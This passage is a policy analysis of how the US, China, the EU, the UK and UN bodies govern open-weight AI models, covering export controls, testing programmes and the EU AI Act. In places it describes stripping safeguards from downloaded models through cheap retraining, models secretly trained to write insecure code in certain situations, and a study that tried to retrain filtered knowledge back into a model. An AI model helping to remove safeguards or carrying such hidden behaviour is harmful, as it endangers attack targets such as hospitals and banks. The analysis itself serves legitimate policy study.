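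The advisory recommends defences to American companies and does not restrict anyone's use of Chinese models. Its stated concern is the threat to "U.S. technological leadership". The administration had not imposed a general ban by early December, when software companies were still lobbying Congress to keep open-weight models available. American firms could still download Z.ai's models, even though the company was already on the Entity List.

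### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Committee on Homeland Security, published the results of a seven-month investigation. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), presents the investigation as the work of both committees, but it gives the chairmen's views, not the position of Congress or of the committees' Democrats.

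The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. They found that American businesses were using Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. Businesses chose the models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the most advanced models, and because no American open model offered the same performance for the price. The chairmen also accused China of using free models to make other countries dependent, with state money covering the developers' losses. They warned that as the models improved, ordinary tests might fail to detect security problems in them.

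The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying from them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove. A company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

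The comparison works well for dependence but less well for spying. A telephone network needs its supplier for repairs and updates, which can give the supplier access to it, whereas a company can run a downloaded model on a server with no connection to China. The remaining danger, which is difficult to rule out, is that someone trained the model to behave badly in certain situations, for example to write insecure code.

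According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic government testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

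These measures would mostly protect people who use Chinese models, and would do much less for people whom criminals attack with them. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power, and cited the attack on South Korean banks as an early example. But a ban on Chinese models in American power companies would not have stopped that attacker. The recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences are more relevant to such attacks.

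Even these critics of China want more open models, if Americans develop them. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, praised the report for identifying the risk of not competing seriously in the market for cheap open models. The software industry is concerned about access to open models. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was emphasising the models' benefits across industries, including lower costs.

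### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

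On 5 December the two companies issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The request went further than the testing programme because the NSA was trying to prevent discoveries, not just examine a finished model. It was feasible because the few companies known to have models this capable were American and kept their weights private. The NSA could hardly make the same request of everyone who had downloaded an equally capable open-weight model.

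The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Restricting the findings gives defenders time, but replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, much longer than open models usually take to catch up with hosted ones. The NSA may also have mixed motives. It helps protect American communications but breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about.

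### Different rules for American and Chinese open models

By the end of 2026, American policy distinguished between models partly by how their developers released them and partly by where they came from.

| | American hosted models | American open-weight models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests before release | Voluntary for the most capable, with up to 30 days of government access | Exempt in August 2026, with a change reported for frontier-level models | Outside the programme, though CAISI tests some of them anyway |
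| Main official concern | Hacking ability | Too few competitive models | Distillation and dependence |
| Government policy on use | Rapid adoption | Adoption and promotion abroad | Warnings about the developers, with House chairmen seeking limits on use |

Some of these differences are reasonable. A government has good reason to keep a rival's software out of its weapons and power stations, and it can also object to distillation. But neither concern has much to do with the danger that a malicious actor will download a model and use it for an attack.

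A model's nationality hardly matters to a criminal or a terrorist. An American model that can break into a hospital's network is as dangerous to the hospital as a Chinese model that is equally capable and equally easy to run. American developers may take more care, and a US court can hold them responsible if they don't. That could reduce the risk if they filter dangerous material out of the training data, but much less if they rely on refusals, which users can remove.

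An official worried mainly about misuse by the Chinese state should want stricter tests for American open models than for Chinese ones. A Chinese open model gives China's armed forces little that they couldn't get directly from its developer, while an American open model that outperforms China's best would give them something new. Current policy goes in the opposite direction.

The best argument for treating American open models leniently is that they have been weaker than Chinese ones. Let *c* be a new model's ability to help with a particular attack, and *b* the ability of the best model that anyone can already download. The new model then raises the ability available to attackers by

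max(0, *c* − *b*).

Suppose the best public model scores 60 on a hacking test. A new open model that scores 55 adds nothing, and one that scores 70 adds ten points, whichever country it comes from. The formula leaves out convenience. A model that scores 55 but runs on a laptop might still help someone who can't run the stronger one. The formula also lets risk build up gradually when each developer compares its model with the last release. Still, it supports exempting weak open models, but not American ones as such.

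Testing open models before release is also practical. American and British testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Twelve days after that assessment, the White House told American developers that their open models were exempt.

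## How China, Europe and international bodies have responded

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government has more say than any other over which models people can download. It encouraged open release for years, then in October 2026 proposed export controls that cover large models. The European Union already has a law on powerful models, while Britain mostly tests them. The United Nations and a series of military summits have warned about AI reaching armed groups, but almost none of their texts are legally binding.

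### Why China supported open release

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes these as two shocks that made Chinese developers rush to build their own language models, many of them open-weight.

Publishing weights suited Chinese companies that were short of chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that developers around the world improve a published model at their own expense, which offsets some of the effect of the American chip restrictions. Open models can also help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia, whose CUDA programming platform keeps many developers tied to its chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), published by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes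 a cycle in which cheap open models win users, the users' work improves the models, and the better models win more users.

These commercial and industrial reasons were still persuasive in the summer of 2026. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that the two aims will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

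Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that the Communist Party is unlikely to turn against open models over their possible use by dissidents, although foreign observers have often expected it to. People in China must pass several identity checks to reach a large audience online, and developers train some political discipline into their models before release. Hacking is a more plausible concern for Beijing, because a foreign criminal who downloads a Chinese model can attack a Chinese power company without passing any of those checks.

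### The talks in July 2026

On 7 July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with options that went as far as barring public release. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the talks had begun in June and also involved the state planning agency. The mildest option was light registration for basic tools, and the strictest would have kept the most capable future models inside China.

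FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the talks to growing concern about what Chinese models could do in a cyberattack. The United States had just used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models for the same reason.

Other ideas under discussion were aimed more at keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands. Officials considered criminalising the theft or leak of a Chinese company's model technology under the National Security Law, and restricting the funding of AI start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). They also asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, and whether to tighten oversight of foreign takeovers, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models,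 Training Data and Chip Technology*, which cites the Financial Times. Restrictions on chip manufacturing and takeovers would not stop terrorists from downloading AI models.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) carries the text of their Announcement No. 48. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

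The ministries would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and altering it to escape detection, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. They would also prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", China's legal category for the data most important to national security, and restrict the export of models trained on less sensitive "important data", whatever the model's size. Exports of high-performance agents would be restricted, or prohibited if the agents were built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work.

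Powerful general-purpose models would be restricted too. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, mentions limits such as 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights, and abilities that rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which is over the size limit.

A model's size and rank are both poor measures of how dangerous it is. A developer could build a very capable hacking model with fewer than two trillion parameters, and a top-ten limit rises as the leading models improve, as does the American "state of the art" threshold.

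Whether a company needs a licence depends on how it supplies the model abroad. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces the Commerce Ministry's explanation, which amounts to the following for a model in the restricted category:

| How the company supplies the model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not covered |
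| As a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not covered |
| On the company's own cloud servers in another country | Licence, which can be automatic |
| As a local installation for a foreign customer | Licence |
| By publishing the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Weights already published | Not covered |

An automatic licence is meant to let a company export almost as soon as it files the paperwork, so the draft would barely slow new releases, at least of restricted models. It does not affect weights that are already published. The ministry did not say whether a company could publish a model in the prohibited category. Presumably it could not, since nobody may export prohibited technology, so a model trained on core data would have to stay private.

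The rule is an odd defence against malicious actors. Z.ai would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a Malaysian bank's servers, and officials could examine the bank. But it would automatically get a licence to publish the same weights for everyone, including criminals. The rule makes more sense as a way to stop particular foreign companies from quietly acquiring Chinese technology.

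In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's longtime embrace of open weights. Chinese officials describe it as the opposite. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises the ministry's position that past open releases are exempt and future ones can have automatic licences. Both descriptions are fair, because little would change at first, but developers of restricted models would have to ask permission before publishing, which no American developer has to do. To restrict a future model that alarmed them, Chinese officials would only need to stop making the licence automatic.

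### Security and commercial motives

The first reason China's Ministry of Commerce gives for controlling AI technology is misuse. Its spokesperson said that tools for generating malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger China and humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) also reports that the spokesperson offered to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. Few governments have linked an AI export rule so directly to non-state actors.

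The concern may well be sincere. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes Chinese officials as worried by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. The same abilities prompted Chinese companies to work on their own models, so Beijing also wanted the capability.

Much of the catalogue serves purposes other than keeping AI models from malicious actors. It covers silicon wafers, which are no use to hackers, and the rules on core data protect Chinese secrets that might be recoverable from a model. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed the need to keep core technologies in the country. Yuyuan Tantian added that transparent rules could give China more influence over international standards. The ministry also promised easier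 exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. This favours China's diplomatic partners, where criminals are no less likely to operate than in other countries.

Looking at whom each rule would affect helps separate the motives. A ban on exporting tools for malicious code would affect people who want to attack someone, while the controls on chip design, solar equipment and private copies of large models would mainly affect foreign companies.

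### What has happened since October

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Meanwhile, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and must decide for themselves whether the requirement applies to them. The registration form asks for the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value. These questions suit a contract with one customer better than a download available worldwide.

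According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and could go ahead with open release and licensing abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) notes that the claim had not been independently verified. If the claim is accurate, the first known use of the new system was to let two leading developers continue as before. Registration remains compulsory until the ministries bring the final catalogue into force.

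### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and makes it available in Europe. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not ban open release or require a licence for it.

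Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build products on the model. The Act exempts open-source models from these last two requirements because anyone can examine the model directly. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that the licence may not, for example, restrict commercial use or impose extra conditions on companies with many users. Kimi K3 might not qualify, since Moonshot requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

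The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate less heavily trained models on the basis of their abilities and reach. A common approximation for the number of training operations is

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and China's proposed 10^26 after about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. K3 is therefore probably over the European line and well under the Chinese one for training, though it exceeds China's limit on size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 to 5 × 10^24 operations, are under both.

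A company that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. After release it must keep assessing those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which covers CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the code, testers must draw out as much of a model's capability as a realistic attacker could. For an open-weight model, that should include retraining it to remove its safeguards.

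For open models, the Act's duties before release are much more useful than its duties after release. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but that works only for hosted models.

The code does not require a company to protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. President Biden's short-lived export rule contained a similar exception for the same sensible reason, which is that securing a weaker model achieves little when a better one is public. The code's exception also means that each strong model a Chinese company releases for download reduces other developers' security obligations under European law.

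People who modify a model mostly fall outside the rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold spares thousands of harmless hobbyists from paperwork that criminals would ignore anyway.

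### Enforcement and the military exclusion

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the code of practice, while Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

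The law still applies to Chinese companies. Offering a model for download in Europe counts as placing it on the market, even if it is free, and a foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. A company that sells hosting to European customers has a reason to comply, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European staff, assets or customers. If a developer's licence excludes Europe, a European firm that builds the model into its own product can become responsible for the model instead, even though it may know little about how the model was made.

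The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A European army can therefore adapt an open-weight model for its own use without following the Act's rules. The developer of a general-purpose model still has to comply if the model also has civilian users. The exclusion leaves defence ministries free to set their own standards, but the Act gives them no direct help in deciding which models are safe to adopt.

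European governments also want open models, in many cases because they worry about relying on American companies for AI. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, by CFG, the Brussels think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models would only replace one dependency with another. It adds that openness does less for the security of AI models than for that of other software, where more people can find and fix faults, because users can easily remove a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* complains more broadly that governments from Brussels to Beijing promote open models while leaving most of the risks unaddressed. The AI Act is a partial exception, although its strongest duties depend on a computing threshold that some capable models do not reach.

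### The United Kingdom

British governments have preferred testing open models to restricting them. In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the Conservative government recognised that open release had benefits but could make misuse easier. Labour promised in its manifesto that year to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. It has also encouraged the state to use open models, announcing a fellowship in July 2025, funded by a $1 million grant from Meta, for engineers to build government tools with models such as Llama.

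The AI Security Institute needs developers' consent to test hosted models before release. It has also looked for safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. Its researchers worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models, on *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtering dangerous biology out of training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than it takes to undo most refusal training. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training and did little harm to the models' other abilities.

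An attacker can restore some of the knowledge left out of a filtered model by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the study, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge. Filtering is probably a poor defence against hacking, because writing and repairing ordinary software requires the same knowledge. In biology, filtering looks more promising than anything else developers can do to an open model, but Britain can only persuade foreign companies to use it.

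A British bill introduced in 2025 would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to make images of child sexual abuse. The ban is workable because nobody has an innocent reason to own such a tool. A similar law could not cover Kimi K3, since nearly everyone who downloads it has a legitimate use for it, though it might cover a version retrained specifically for attacks.

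### The United Nations and military summits

Diplomats were warning about terrorists and AI long before they discussed published model weights. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups and the risk of proliferation". Under another, policy measures should not hamper access to peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The principles are a political commitment, not a treaty obligation, and they concern weapons rather than the civilian models that an armed group might adapt.

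In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. It lists proliferation to "non-State actors" among the possible dangers, along with an arms race and miscalculation. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which appeared in a 2025 report. Several states raised the possibility of terrorists and armed groups acquiring military AI, as they had in UNIDIR's consultations. Neither the resolution nor the states' submissions oblige governments to act.

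The military AI summits have produced more detailed promises but less agreement. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul includes a warning about weapons of mass destruction that names "state and non-state actors including terrorist groups". It also supports controls to keep harmful military AI away from irresponsible actors, provided the controls do not undermine fair access to AI for civilian purposes. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed it.

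Fewer countries signed at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did. The commitments Reuters described concern human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They are not legally binding, and they deal with how armed forces use their own AI, so they do not restrain insurgent groups that use downloaded models.

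Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every state to refrain from helping non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass laws against such acquisition and control materials and technology that could contribute to it. The Security Council had in mind goods such as centrifuge parts and pathogens. A government could argue that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon is also a relevant technology, but that argument would be hard to sustain for a general-purpose model that merely contains a lot of biological knowledge. Each state decides how to carry out the resolution, so a government that wanted its companies to publish models could interpret it narrowly.

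### Developing countries' case for open models

Many governments outside the United States, China and Europe can't afford to train a large model and would rather adapt an existing one than rent access to one. Open weights let them add local languages, keep sensitive data within the country and continue working if a foreign supplier cuts them off. The risk of being cut off became real in June 2026 with the American order on Mythos and Fable.

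consensusdrift, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and 40 of those disclose how they were built. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 from scratch, and four did both, so 23 of the 40, or 58 percent, made some use of open weights. Not all of these countries are poor, and the richer ones are probably more likely to train from scratch. The figures may therefore understate how much poorer governments depend on open models.

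Developing countries have won support in UN texts for access to AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping them build AI capacity. Two months later, in the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to develop and share safe open-source software, data and AI models. Neither text is binding, and both concern civilian uses. The warnings about armed groups come mostly from separate discussions on military AI, so the UN has never had to decide how to widen access while keeping the technology from such groups.

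Free models can still create dependence. Lawfare compares them with the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to developing countries 20 years ago. Ethiopia could no longer do without its network, and it took years and a rival Chinese supplier for the country to regain some bargaining power over it. A downloaded model doesn't need its supplier in the same way, but Lawfare argues that the weights are of little use without chips, cloud services and skills, much of which may also come from China.

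The case for access is strong for the models most of these projects need. A health ministry that wants a chatbot in Amharic can start from a moderately capable model, which few people propose to withhold. The case is weaker for the few frontier models, which poor countries would struggle to run and which could do them the most damage. A state with three people in its national cyber team has more to fear from a freely available GLM-5.3 than the United States does, but that team may have no other tool as good and no hosted supplier it can rely on.

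### Whom each government can reach

| | Its own developers | Hosts | Users | Foreign publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Proposed licences, automatic for most open releases | Content rules for public services in China | Identity checks and surveillance inside China | Only if they want to serve the Chinese public |
| European Union | Legal duties and fines | Few duties, unless they become a model's provider | Ordinary criminal law | Covered by law, but hard to punish without European assets or customers |
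| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | No special duties for AI misuse | Ordinary criminal law, plus the proposed offence for child abuse tools | Public testing of their models |
| UN bodies and military summits | None | None | None | None, except through member states |

The US approach falls between those of the EU and Britain. The government asks American developers of hosted models to accept tests and can put pressure on American hosts, but it has little power over a company that publishes models from Beijing.

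The governments in the table can take action against a criminal abroad who already has the weights only through extradition and arrest, which are slow. Otherwise, they can act on the developer before the weights are released or respond to the attack. The developers of the strongest open models are in China, so how Chinese officials handle a licence application affects a hospital in Spain or Kenya more than anything its own government says about open weights.

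Other countries can try to influence that decision. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China's ministries and American officials have both named AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure as a danger, so they could start with a narrow question, such as which hacking abilities should disqualify a model from an automatic licence. Such an agreement would bind Z.ai and Moonshot in a way that no European fine or UN resolution does. But Beijing would presumably want something similar from Washington, which has so far promised American developers of open models that they will not need a licence.
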